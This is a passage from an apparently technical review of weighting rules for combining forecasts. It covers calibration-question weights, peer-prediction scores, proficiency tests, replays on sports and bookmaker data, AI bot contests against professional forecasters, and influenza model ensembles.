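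The objection is partly right. In this example, the weighted pool's average log score on the test is −1.14, compared with −0.69 for equal weights. If the coin is fair, the weighted pool's expected log score on the tenth toss, averaged over all possible records of nine tosses, is −0.83. The test therefore exaggerates the harm from weighting when heads and tails happen to balance, but weights based on nine tosses are still worse than equal weights here.

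Later tests held back more questions. In 2008, Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 questions each, split each panel's questions in half, and used each half to set weights for forecasting the other. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, tried every possible split, which means 1,022 for ten questions. Colson and Cooke used Eggstaff and colleagues' code on the 33 newer panels but preferred splits that set the weights with 80% of the questions. Cooke and colleagues later extended that test to 49 panels.

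| Test | Questions held back | Cases in which performance weights scored better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 panels |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 panels |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 panels |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 panels |

These results overlap because the 49 panels include the earlier 33. Some of the 62 are also parts of a single large panel with the same experts. Cooke, who devised the method, co-authored the last two tests. Even so, 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely if performance weights had no advantage on this measure.

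In the 49 panels, the product of calibration and information was typically 1.63 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. The gain came from narrower ranges. Performance weights had a lower average calibration score than equal weights (0.43 compared with 0.54) but a much higher information score. In the 33-panel study, the information score was about twice as high with performance weights, which Cooke and colleagues say corresponds roughly to ranges half as wide.

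That trade may be less attractive than the ratio suggests, because a panel with ten questions leaves only two for the test. By Cooke's formula, a pool whose 90% ranges captured 90% of the answers would average a calibration score of about 0.56 on two questions, and one whose ranges captured only 75% would still average about 0.44. Doubling the information score would more than make up for that loss, so a clearly overconfident pool can still score higher overall. An organiser who cares about rare, extreme outcomes might prefer the wider ranges.

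The evidence that performance weighting improves point forecasts is weaker. Cooke and colleagues compared three combinations with the true answers to 570 calibration questions. The typical error was 65% larger for a plain average of the experts' medians than for the median of the performance-weighted pool, and 46% larger than for the median of the equal-weight pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining whole distributions rather than averaging medians, and the weights reduced the error by only about a further 12%. Even that 12% may be too high, since the comparison appears to use the same questions to set and test the weights.

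### Where performance weights help, and how stable they are

The advantage of performance weights varied widely between panels. In a panel of five experts on errors by flight crews, performance weights scored over seven times as high as equal weights on the held-back questions. In a panel of eight on surgical procedures, they scored less than half as high as equal weights, and they did worse no matter how many questions were used to set them.

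Performance weights helped most when a panel had at least one very well-calibrated expert. In panels where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high as equal weights, compared with 1.2 times in the other panels. The number of experts and the number of calibration questions made little difference.

More questions didn't help across panels, and Eggstaff and colleagues suggest that there may be a maximum useful number, although very few panels had enough questions to test this. Within a panel, weighting did improve with more questions. The typical ratio in the 33 panels rose from 1.22 when 10% of the questions (often just one) were used to set the weights to 1.44 when 80% were used. One question provides almost no information about calibration, so the advantage at 10% probably came from giving more weight to experts with narrow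 ranges.

The weights can be very unstable. One panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions. Cooke and colleagues calculated its weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. The choice of which three questions to drop could therefore determine which expert received all the weight. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such a test supports the method in general but not the particular weights a panel uses.

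They also tested whether the differences between experts could be due to chance. For each panel, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly reassigning the answers to each question among the experts. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed the 95th percentile of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 cases. The real score did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

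This is strong evidence that some experts are persistently more overconfident than others. But forecasters can differ in skill while the record is still too short to estimate good weights, which is why equal weights did better in the earlier calculations. So the evidence doesn't refute the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights, although Cooke and colleagues argue that it does.

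The classical model is of limited use for forecasts of one-off events because the calibration questions may call for different skills from the target questions. In an early experiment, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found that answers to general-knowledge questions did not predict how well experts would do on questions from their own field. Even questions from the right field may not be similar enough to the target questions. An expert who can estimate next month's benchmark scores may have no special insight into whether AI will solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030.

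The other problem is that nearly all of this evidence comes from experts estimating quantities, not the probabilities of events. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) notes that event probabilities need far more calibration questions. With quantities, every answer tests the same four stated probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Someone who forecasts ten events may use ten different probabilities, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether a 30% forecast should have been 20%.

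### Weights based on how people forecast

Hanea and colleagues looked for weights that need no calibration questions. They compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, most of them linear pools that gave more weight to people who showed some sign of skill. These signs included:

- the number of different reasons a person gave, which analysts counted from her written comments
- the length of those comments, as a measure of engagement
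- how far she changed her forecast after a group discussion
- how close her forecast was to 0% or 100%, as a measure of informativeness
- how narrow a range she gave around her best estimate

Only one of the three data sets had enough information to test every method. In it, 25 people, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, judged whether 25 findings from social and behavioural science had held up when other researchers repeated the studies. The other two data sets came from a US intelligence forecasting tournament and covered 155 and 304 events.

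The 15 methods in the main comparison had very similar average Brier scores. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 for the 25 findings, from 0.09 to 0.10 for the 155 events, and from 0.06 to 0.08 for the 304 events, where only a few of the methods could be used. The widest range comes from the smallest data set. If two methods' forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, the difference between their average Brier scores over 25 questions can have a standard deviation of up to 0.02 from luck alone, so a gap of 0.04 between the best and worst of 15 methods is unsurprising.

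On the 25 findings, weighting by reasons gave some of the worst Brier scores of the 21 methods, even though people who gave more reasons for their forecasts on those findings also tended to be more accurate. Weighting by changes of mind did best on one measure of accuracy and was among the worst on the others. Weighting by range width did better, and four of the five methods with the best Brier scores used it in some form. Hanea and colleagues see this as some support for asking people for ranges.

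The most consistent method gave everyone equal weight and extremized the plain average. It was among the best on at least three of the four measures in each data set. However, Hanea and colleagues chose how far to extremize using the known outcomes, which an organiser can't do in advance. Extremizing also suited these questions, because the average forecast was on the correct side of 50% more than 84% of the time. The plain average and the median often ranked near the bottom, but Hanea and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether these signs of skill are worth the effort of collecting.

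All these weights reward behaviour that only sometimes accompanies accuracy. Narrow ranges and forecasts near 0% or 100% can reflect knowledge, but the classical-model panels suggest that they often reflect overconfidence. Forecasters can also write longer comments if they learn that length earns them more weight.

### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

Peer prediction scores forecasters by comparing their forecasts with other people's. Researchers developed it to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019) used it to find accurate forecasters before any question had resolved.

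A simple example shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions. Ann is right 80% of the time, Ben 70% and Cara 60%, whichever answer is correct, and their mistakes are independent. Ann and Ben then agree 62% of the time, because both are right on 56% of questions and both are wrong on 6%. Ann and Cara agree 56% of the time, and Ben and Cara 54%. Ann agrees most with the others because she is right most often.

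An organiser can recover each person's accuracy from these three rates alone. If two people are right with probabilities ½ + a and ½ + b, they agree with probability ½ + 2ab. The three pairs' agreement rates exceed ½ by 0.12, 0.06 and 0.04. Multiplying the two figures for Ann's pairs and dividing by the third gives 0.12 × 0.06/0.04 = 0.18, which equals 2a² for Ann, so a is 0.3 and her accuracy is 80%. The organiser has to assume that the members do better than chance, because a group whose members were wrong as often as these are right would produce the same agreement rates.

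Wang and colleagues tested five scores based on this idea. Three measure how strongly a person's forecasts correlate with other people's across many questions. The other two replace each missing outcome with a stand-in based on the group's forecasts. One of these, the surrogate scoring rule, randomly draws a "yes" or "no" using everyone else's average probability. It then estimates how often these stand-ins are wrong and corrects for the errors.

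For example, suppose the stand-in is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the true answer. When the stand-in is yes, the corrected score is 0.8 times the person's score for a yes minus 0.2 times the score for a no, all divided by 0.6. A forecast of 90% has Brier scores of 0.01 for a yes and 0.81 for a no, so its corrected score is −0.257 when the stand-in is yes and 1.077 when it is no. If the true answer is yes, these average 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, which is the forecast's true score. A single corrected score is very noisy, so the method needs many questions, but they don't have to resolve.

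For each question, Wang and colleagues ranked the people who had answered it, kept the top scorers (ten people or a tenth of all forecasters, whichever was larger), and took the plain average of their forecasts. They tested this on 14 data sets: four from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting contest; three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, another long-running contest; and seven from experiments at MIT. The table gives average Brier scores, halved to match the one-sided scale used here. The ranges cover the five peer scores. The extremized pool is a logarithmic pool of everyone's forecasts with the log-odds doubled.

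| Data sets | Plain average of everyone | Extremized pool of everyone | Plain average of people selected by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project (4) | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.041–0.044 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition (3) | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.079–0.088 |
| MIT experiments (7) | 0.205 | 0.263 | 0.160–0.172 |
| All 14 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.111–0.115 |

Selecting people by agreement improved on the plain average by a fifth to a quarter overall. Depending on the peer score, the improvement was statistically significant in 8 to 10 of the 14 data sets, and the plain average was significantly better in one. The scores also tracked actual accuracy, since about 60% of the people ranked in the top 30% by all five scores were also in the top 30% by their true Brier scores.

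In the two contests, though, extremizing everyone's forecasts did at least as well as selecting people. Some of the benefit of selection may have come from choosing more confident forecasters. The MIT experiments provide better evidence that agreement can identify skill. The majority was wrong more often in those experiments, so extremizing made the forecasts worse, but selection still improved them on average.

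Agreement-based scores need many forecasts per person. Wang and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 15, and in most of the data sets the average person made between 30 and 60. They suggest that gains were smaller in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition because its participants each made fewer forecasts. An organiser with a large set of unresolved questions could collect enough forecasts immediately, but might wait years for the same number of questions to resolve.

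The main weakness is the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose Ben and Cara read the same sources, so they often make the same mistakes and agree 70% of the time instead of 54%. If nothing else changes, the same calculation puts Ann's accuracy at 63%, Ben's at 95% and Cara's at 72%, so Ann, the most accurate of the three, appears to be the least accurate. If most of a panel underestimates AI progress, as earlier panels have, agreement-based weighting would give less weight to the members who don't.

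Wang and colleagues found a milder failure in one MIT data set, where the majority was right on only 62% of the questions. The groups selected by agreement scored between 0.261 and 0.268, worse than the plain average's 0.237. But in another, where the majority was right even less often, selection usually helped. To predict when the method will fail, the organiser therefore needs to know both how often the majority is wrong and whether the people who agree with one another have the same reasons for being wrong.

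### Short tests of forecasting ability

A test of general ability avoids this circularity, because it has correct answers. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that intelligence measured before a geopolitical tournament consistently predicted accuracy in it. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) reports that past accuracy is still the best single predictor where a record exists.

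Researchers have since developed tests specifically for forecasting. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that combines cognitive tasks with forecasting questions about real events. The cognitive tasks include using base rates and updating beliefs on new evidence. These abilities predicted accuracy even after controlling for general intelligence. The test explained 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy on a wide variety of events, though a newsletter post about it, *the forecasting proficiency test*, gives the figure as more than 60%.

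Either figure would be high compared with what a short track record can explain. In the earlier skill model, with standard deviations of 0.03 for skill and 0.15 for luck, a track record would need 75 resolved questions to explain 75% of the variance in true skill and about 38 to explain 60%.

The test will probably explain less of the variance within a panel of experienced forecasters, whose skill varies less than the general population's. If the standard deviation of skill in the panel were half that in the original study, and the test were equally precise, the share would fall from 75% to 43%. Superforecasters' results also suggest some caution in using the test to exclude people. Two-thirds of them scored above the 75th percentile, so admitting only the top quarter would have excluded a third of them.

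An hour of testing may still be too long for busy domain experts. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024) describes how to shorten such tests by choosing the most informative tasks for people of different skill levels, as adaptive school exams do.

A test result could give an organiser a better prior than assuming everyone is equally skilled. Suppose the test predicts that one forecaster's average Brier score will be 0.02 better than another's, and that their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. The earlier formula gives the first forecaster a weight of 75% before any question has resolved. If the test explains 75% of the variance in skill, the remaining uncertainty about each person's skill has a standard deviation of 0.015. After ten resolved questions, the organiser should move her estimate of a person's skill only about 9% of the way from the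 test's prediction to the measured score.

Weighting forecasters by a test of general forecasting ability assumes that the test predicts accuracy on the target questions as well as it did in the original study. The test doesn't measure knowledge of a particular subject, so this weighting could give too little weight to a domain expert who reasons less carefully about probabilities but knows something the other forecasters don't.

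## Weighting rules replayed on resolved forecasting contests

Researchers can test performance weights more directly on contests whose questions have all resolved. They can replay the recorded forecasts in order, use a rule to set the weights for each question from earlier outcomes, and compare the resulting score with that of equal weights. The result is a fair guide to live forecasting only if neither the rule nor its settings depend on later outcomes.

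### Five seasons of American football

Dani, Madani and colleagues (2012), in *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions*, tested aggregation rules on past forecasts of 1,319 National Football League games from 2000 to 2004. The forecasts came from ProbabilitySports, an online contest with 625 entrants in the first season and 2,231 in the last. A forecast earned 100 points minus 400 times its Brier score, so always forecasting 50% earned zero. With about 264 games in a season, a 100-point difference in season totals corresponds to a difference of just under 0.001 in average Brier score.

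More than half of the entrants finished below zero in every season, but the plain average of all entrants' forecasts scored between 2,561 and 3,371 points. According to Dani and colleagues, many entrants predicted well but gave extreme probabilities too often and lost heavily when they were wrong. Averaging makes the forecasts less extreme. Even an average of only the entrants who finished below zero would have placed between 23rd and 78th.

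The replay compared the plain average with several rules that adjusted their weights after each game. One version of exponential weights treated a skipped forecast as 50%, and another left the entrant's relative weight unchanged. Exponentiated gradient went through all the past games three times before each new one, each time shifting weight towards entrants who would have reduced the error. In a simulated betting market, entrants who won their bets had more money to bet on later games. Another rule averaged the forecasts of the 30 entrants with the best scores so far. Dani and colleagues' Variance algorithm gave more weight to entrants who stayed close to the consensus.

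The table shows how many more or fewer points each rule scored than the plain average.

| Rule | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, skipped game counts as 50% | +240 | −33 | −156 | +45 | −272 |
| Exponential weights, skipped game ignored | +314 | +70 | −57 | +144 | −25 |
| Exponentiated gradient | +266 | −11 | +54 | +73 | −234 |
| Simulated market | +529 | −92 | −181 | +99 | −168 |
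| Average of the top 30 so far | +303 | +15 | −33 | +433 | −385 |
| Variance algorithm, everyone | +418 | +86 | +65 | +200 | +85 |
| Variance algorithm, top 20 only | +626 | +88 | +49 | +583 | −27 |
| Best entrant, known only afterwards | +624 | +871 | +777 | +920 | +376 |

The last season, 2004, is the most informative because it was the only one not used to tune the rules. Dani and colleagues used the first four seasons to choose settings such as the learning rate for every rule except the plain average and the full Variance algorithm. The six tuned rules beat the plain average in 17 of 24 cases in those four seasons, but all six did worse than it in 2004.

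Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because the best entrant's lead over the plain average was also smallest in 2004, which left less to gain from finding good forecasters. Dani and colleagues suggest that the entrants as a group were becoming more skilled. But an organiser who had picked any of the six rules because of its four good seasons would have done worse in the fifth than with equal weights.

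Even when rules have no settings to tune, the best of many may simply be lucky. If ten rules are no better than the plain average but their forecasts typically differ from it by five percentage points, luck over 60 questions can make the best of them look about 0.01 better in average Brier score, which is more than any rule gained in a football season.

Dani and colleagues also tried standard machine-learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines. None beat the plain average, even when trained on a large sample of games from the whole period. The average forecast favoured the wrong team in about a third of games, and there was little sign that any method could pick winners more often, so any improvement had to come from better probabilities.

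### The first games of a season

Dani and colleagues report season totals, not a game-by-game comparison, but they explain why exponential weights often disappointed. Many aggressive forecasters were right in the first few games and received high weights. Following them afterwards lost more points than it gained.

Suppose the favourite has a true 65% chance of winning every game. One entrant always forecasts 65% and a more aggressive one always forecasts 95%. If the favourites win the first three games, which has a 27% chance of happening, the aggressive entrant leads by 0.36 Brier points, and exponential weights with a learning rate of 2 give her twice the other's weight. Her expected Brier score is 0.09 worse per game, but the expected cumulative gap takes about 40 games to reach two standard deviations. With hundreds of entrants, many aggressive ones will be at the top of the table in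 September, and a rule that learns quickly will give them extra weight.

The contest's college basketball data are closer to a test on a short record, because each season had only about 60 playoff games. Exponential weights beat the plain average by 23 points in 2001, lost to it by 12 in 2002, and beat it by 12 in 2003. Over 60 games, the largest of these differences is only about 0.001 per game. The Variance algorithm did better, with gains of 40, 99 and 88 points.

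How a weighting rule handles skipped forecasts can matter more than how it updates its weights. Ignoring skipped games instead of counting them as 50% forecasts improved exponential weights by 74 to 247 points in every football season.

### Judging reliability by distance from the consensus

The Variance algorithm assumes that each forecast equals the true probability plus random noise, and that some forecasters are noisier than others. It first estimates the true probabilities with the plain average of the forecasts. It then measures each forecaster's mean squared distance from that estimate over all the games so far, and weights each forecaster by the inverse of this distance. The weighted average becomes the new estimate, and the algorithm repeats the measuring and weighting.

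For example, suppose Ann, Ben and Cara forecast two games. Ann says 60% and 40%, Ben says 70% and 50%, and Cara says 95% and 15%. The plain averages are 75% and 35%. Ann and Ben each have a mean squared distance of 0.0125 from these averages and Cara has 0.04, so the weights become 43%, 43% and 14%. The new estimates are 69% and 41%. These are closer to Ann's and Ben's forecasts, so Cara's weight drops to 3% in the next round. It settles at about 1%, with estimates of 65% and 45%.

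The algorithm does not use game results, which makes it attractive when few questions have resolved, because it can learn from every question that forecasters have answered. In the football contest it beat the plain average in all five seasons, but by an average of only about 0.0016 per game. If its forecasts typically differed from the plain average by three percentage points, that lead would be about two standard deviations from zero. Dani and colleagues also counted individual games in 2003 and 2004, and the algorithm won significantly more than it lost in each season, but only at the 10% level.

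The algorithm suited this contest because many entrants were overconfident. Their extreme forecasts were far from the consensus, so the algorithm reduced their influence before they scored badly. Like the agreement-based scores that Wang and colleagues tested, it would also reduce the influence of someone who was right when most people were wrong.

In a small group it can fail completely. If the optimist, the 50% forecaster and the sceptic from the earlier example always say 80%, 50% and 20%, the plain average is always 50%. The 50% forecaster then has a distance of zero and immediately gets all the weight, whatever the outcomes. An organiser with only a few forecasters would have to cap the weights or shrink them towards equality.

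Dani and colleagues also replayed periods of two, three and four seasons, using only the roughly 100 people who had entered every season. The Variance algorithm beat the plain average by 343 points over four seasons but lost to it by about 100 points over both two and three seasons. Both methods beat the best individual over three and four seasons.

In each season, the plain average of these regular entrants outscored the plain average of all entrants by between 43 and 180 points. Leaving out casual entrants therefore had an effect similar to the Variance algorithm's, without estimating individual skill. But an organiser in 2000 could not have known who would still be entering in 2003.

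### Bookmakers' odds

A contest with hundreds of amateurs contains many poor forecasts that a weighting rule can discount. Vovk and Zhdanov instead tested their rule on professionals, using the odds of eight bookmakers on 6,473 English football matches and of four bookmakers on 10,087 tennis matches.

They turned odds into probabilities by dividing the inverse of each result's payout by the sum of the inverses, which is usually 5–15% above one because of the bookmaker's margin. If a bookmaker pays £1.80 for each pound staked on one player and £2.00 on the other, the inverses are 0.556 and 0.5, which add up to 1.056, so the probabilities are 53% and 47%.

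The table shows the furthest each rule's total score fell behind the best bookmaker's at any point. On Vovk and Zhdanov's scale, the tennis figures are twice their one-sided Brier values.

| Rule | Football, 8 bookmakers | Tennis, 4 bookmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Vovk and Zhdanov's rule | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.06 | 4.65 |
| Following the current leader | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Plain average | 2.54 | 3.79 |

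Vovk and Zhdanov's rule did well in both sports, while the ranking of the other rules changed. Bayesian model averaging came closest to the best bookmaker in football but fell furthest behind in tennis, so its football results were a poor guide to its tennis results. Vovk and Zhdanov also ran some rules with the settings that proved best for each data set, but they call this "data snooping" and do not treat the results as a fair comparison.

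Even if the plain average's largest deficit to the best bookmaker had come at the end of the tennis data, the average would have trailed by less than 0.0002 per match on the one-sided scale. At that rate, it would lose about 0.002 points in total over the first ten matches. Learning weights here does almost nothing early on, but it protects against a small loss that builds up over thousands of matches.

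Some bookmakers performed poorly. In football, one was clearly worse than the others, and Vovk and Zhdanov suggest that its unusually large margin made its odds a less precise guide to probabilities. An organiser could have noticed that margin before the first match.

Vovk and Zhdanov also tested the rule on overlapping matches, where it can't update its weights between them, and the results looked the same. A short delay hardly matters over thousands of matches, but it does matter for the panel discussed earlier, which must answer ten questions before the first one resolves.

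### Four years of geopolitical questions

The Good Judgment Project's forecasts resemble those of most panels more closely, because people had to research each question themselves. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used four years of these forecasts to find out why some ways of combining them score better than others. They separate three sources of improvement: reducing noise (random variation unrelated to the event), reducing bias (a tendency to forecast too high or too low), and bringing together information that only some forecasters have.

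For people who worked alone and had no training, the plain average of forecasts made 30 days before the outcome improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the score by 0.07, but averaging also pulled forecasts too close to 50% and discarded some information, which worsened it by 0.02. Averaging probits, the transformation described earlier, avoided most of that loss.

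Satopää and colleagues then added three adjustments that require past outcomes or further information about the forecasts. The first used only the most recent forecasts on each question. The second gave more weight to people with accurate records and to people who updated their forecasts often. The third, recalibration, shifted every combined forecast by the same amount on the probit scale and stretched or compressed it by the same factor.

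Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination of the three adjustments. The other two slightly increased the information in the combined forecast but had little effect on accuracy after recalibration. For superforecasters, averaging did about as well as any of these methods, except shortly before the outcome.

To forecast each question, Satopää and colleagues estimated forecasters' accuracy from all the other questions, including later ones. An organiser in the first months of the tournament would have had only a small fraction of that evidence. The comparison therefore favours performance weights, but even so they contributed little.

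However, the formula also limited the effect of differences in accuracy. It multiplied a forecaster's accuracy (1 minus her average Brier score) by a measure of how often she updated, with each raised to a power between 0 and 1. Forecasters with Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.30 have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7, so if they update equally often, the better one gets at most 56% of their combined weight. Someone who updates ten times can get up to ten times the weight of someone who forecasts once. The results are therefore weak evidence about rules that quickly give most of the weight to a few people with good scores.

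Recalibration estimates only two numbers for the whole group, so it should require less data than estimating each forecaster's skill. But even with four years of questions, it sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome. Satopää and colleagues suspect overfitting and suggest shrinking the two numbers towards values that leave the forecast unchanged.

### Choosing a small group

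Selecting the best forecasters and averaging their forecasts is a simple form of performance weighting, in which each forecaster gets either an equal weight or zero. It requires less precise estimates than setting a separate weight for each person, but the organiser still has to decide how many forecasters to keep.

The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters show that selecting forecasters can work when they have a long record. At the end of each year, the project picked the top 2% of forecasters and let them work together the next year. These forecasters were much more accurate than the project's other groups. Luck in the selection year cannot explain their later accuracy, because the project chose them before they made these forecasts. But working together may explain part of it, and the project had a full year of scores to base its selection on.

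Selecting forecasters has worked less well among ordinary Metaculus users. One comparison of 1,033 yes-or-no questions, each with at least 50 forecasters, ranked people by their reputation before each question opened. The median forecast of the top five was less accurate than the median of everyone else. The top 30 did better than everyone else on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but not on more popular ones. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, no top group of 5 to 30 people was more accurate on average than the full crowd, which included them.

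Removing the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputations also made the crowd's forecast slightly worse. New users start with a reputation just below average, so this may have removed more newcomers than bad forecasters. Small groups had another disadvantage because the comparison scored forecasts over a question's whole lifetime. Five people's forecasts can go out of date, while a large crowd usually includes someone who has just updated.

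Metaculus's weighted forecast beat the ordinary crowd forecast in most of these comparisons. It gives more weight to forecasters with better records while still including everyone else, but it also extremizes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the weights.

### AI teams against professional forecasters

Selecting a small group worked much better in FutureEval, a series of contests in which Metaculus compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with professional forecasters. Metaculus takes the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. The bot team's score on each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability, so zero means the two teams did equally well.

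Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26 against ten professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. These scores mean that the top-ten team typically gave the actual outcome 0.3% less probability than the professionals did (for instance, 49.9% instead of 50%), and the full team gave it about 11% less (44% instead of 50%).

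*FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the organisers of the spring contest used separate questions to pick the ten bots and to compare them with the professionals, so the selection did not bias the comparison. The bots answered 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. The organisers ranked the bots on the other 198 and used the 99 shared questions only to compare the teams. The top-ten team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). If the summer contest followed the same rule, its figure of −0.26 is also free of this bias.

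The selection still used information that an organiser would not have had at the start. The 99 shared questions were a random sample from each week's questions, so the other 198 came from the same months, and the final ranking depended on outcomes that arrived after many of the shared forecasts. This is a good test of whether a bot that does well on some questions also does well on similar ones, but it doesn't show how soon the organisers could have identified the ten.

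The spring results suggest that the differences between strong and weak bots were large and fairly stable. Six of the ten bots that the organisers chose from a field of 173 were also among the ten best on the 99 shared questions. A random choice of ten would include fewer than one of the ten best on average.

Rankings have been less stable in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest for humans and AI systems with only about 50 questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that just two of the humans and two of the AI systems in the spring top ten were in the top ten again midway through the summer contest.

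The spring contest's 198 questions were too few to rank the best bots reliably. The top ten had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9 relative to the field, and each average had a confidence interval about 8.5 points wide. This is a reason to weight the selected bots equally.

In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. The four-bot team scored best, but the results were too noisy to recommend four bots over three or ten. The confidence interval for the ten-bot team implies that its score on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much noise, a true gap of 1.25 points would need about 840 questions to reach two standard errors.

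Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the professionals. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, yet the two teams scored nearly the same. This is possibly because the professionals could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so their individual forecasts already had some of the benefit of combining. The bots could not see the professionals' answers when they forecast.

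### When weak forecasters do harm

The football crowd did well even though many of its members were poor forecasters, while a team of all the bots did much worse than a team of the ten best. The difference may depend on whether the weak members make the same mistakes.

Suppose half of 100 forecasters typically miss the true probability by 10 percentage points and the other half by 30. If all their errors are independent, the average of all 100 forecasts misses by about 2 points, and dropping the weaker half improves the expected Brier score by 0.0003. But if the weaker half also share an error of 20 points in the same direction, the full average is 10 points off, and dropping them improves the score by about 0.01.

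Precise weights within the stronger half would add very little. If 25 of its members typically miss by 8 points and the other 25 by 12, the best possible weights would improve the expected score by about 0.00003 over equal weights.

The football contest resembles the first case. Entrants made extreme forecasts in different directions, so even the average forecast of those with negative scores was good. The bots are more likely to share mistakes. In the spring contest, 65 of the 173 were Metaculus's own, and all 65 used the same prompt with different AI models or search tools. Eleven used the same model and differed only in how they searched for information. Weighting every bot equally therefore gave a single prompt 38% of the total weight. The median offers some protection against a few extreme forecasts, but not against a large group that is wrong in the same direction.

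An organiser could reduce this problem before any question resolves by giving one vote to each family of similar bots instead of one to each bot. The contest results do not show how much this would narrow the gap between −0.26 and −12.08, because many of the other bots may simply have been weak.

Ranking forecasters by their own scores also doesn't measure how much they add to the group. David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weights based on each forecaster's contribution, which is how much worse the group's score becomes without her. Suppose three forecasters always say 30%, a fourth always says 70%, and each event has a 50% chance of happening. All four have the same expected Brier score, 0.29. Their average forecast is 40%, with an expected score of 0.26. Without the fourth forecaster, the group's expected score rises to 0.29, so she contributes 0.03. Removing one of the other three moves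 the average closer to 50% and lowers the expected score to 0.254, so each of them makes a small negative contribution.

Contributions are also noisy when few questions have resolved. In this example, the fourth forecaster's measured contribution is 0.13 when the event happens and −0.07 when it doesn't. She would need about 44 independent questions for her expected contribution to be two standard deviations above zero.

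Very weak forecasters are easier to identify. If a forecaster's Brier score is 0.10 worse than the group's, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question as assumed earlier, the gap reaches two standard deviations after nine independent questions. A gap of 0.02 would take more than 200. An organiser can therefore drop very bad forecasters long before she can rank the rest. Overconfident forecasters can take longer to identify because their scores vary more, and it took about 40 games to identify the football entrant.

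## Live forecasting ensembles that started without a track record

Organisations that publish combined forecasts every week or quarter have to set the weights using only the questions that have resolved so far, whereas researchers replaying past forecasts can choose or tune a rule after they know the outcomes. In the health examples below, the forecasters are mostly statistical models run by separate teams, and the combined forecast is called an ensemble.

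### Influenza weights that start equal

Every week during the flu season, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the percentage of outpatient visits that involve flu-like illness, for the whole country and for ten regions. McAndrew and Reich (2019), in *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data*, combined 21 models that forecast this percentage one to four weeks ahead. Each model gave a probability to every possible value in steps of 0.1 percentage points. They combined the models in a linear pool and scored it with the log score.

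Their adaptive ensemble starts each season with equal weights and updates them every week. For each result so far, it divides one unit of credit between the models in proportion to each model's weight times the probability it gave to the actual value. If two equally weighted models gave that value 20% and 10%, they get two-thirds and one-third of the credit. The models' average credit sets their new weights, and the calculation repeats until the weights settle. A shrinkage prior pulls them towards equality:

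weight = (average credit + ρ/M)/(1 + ρ),

where M is the number of models and ρ is the strength of the prior. McAndrew and Reich set ρ to 0.08, the value that did best in a season they kept out of the comparison. A model with 30% of the credit then gets a weight of 28%, and a model with no credit gets 0.35%.

This prior has the same influence all season, whereas most priors matter less as data accumulate. Its influence stays constant because the CDC keeps revising its recent figures, so even a longer record is partly unreliable. This means the prior provides no extra caution in the first weeks. With almost no prior, nearly all the weight sometimes jumped from one model to another, and the ensemble didn't always beat equal weights. When ρ, the strength of the prior, was 0.20, which is above the best value, the ensemble beat equal weights in every season.

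The table shows the adaptive ensemble's lead in average log score.

| Compared with | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.13 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.21 |
| Fixed weights from past seasons | +0.02 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The adaptive ensemble's average lead over equal weights is about 0.13, so it typically gave the actual value about 13% more probability. None of its differences from the past-season weights is statistically significant, although by 2017–18 those weights drew on seven earlier seasons.

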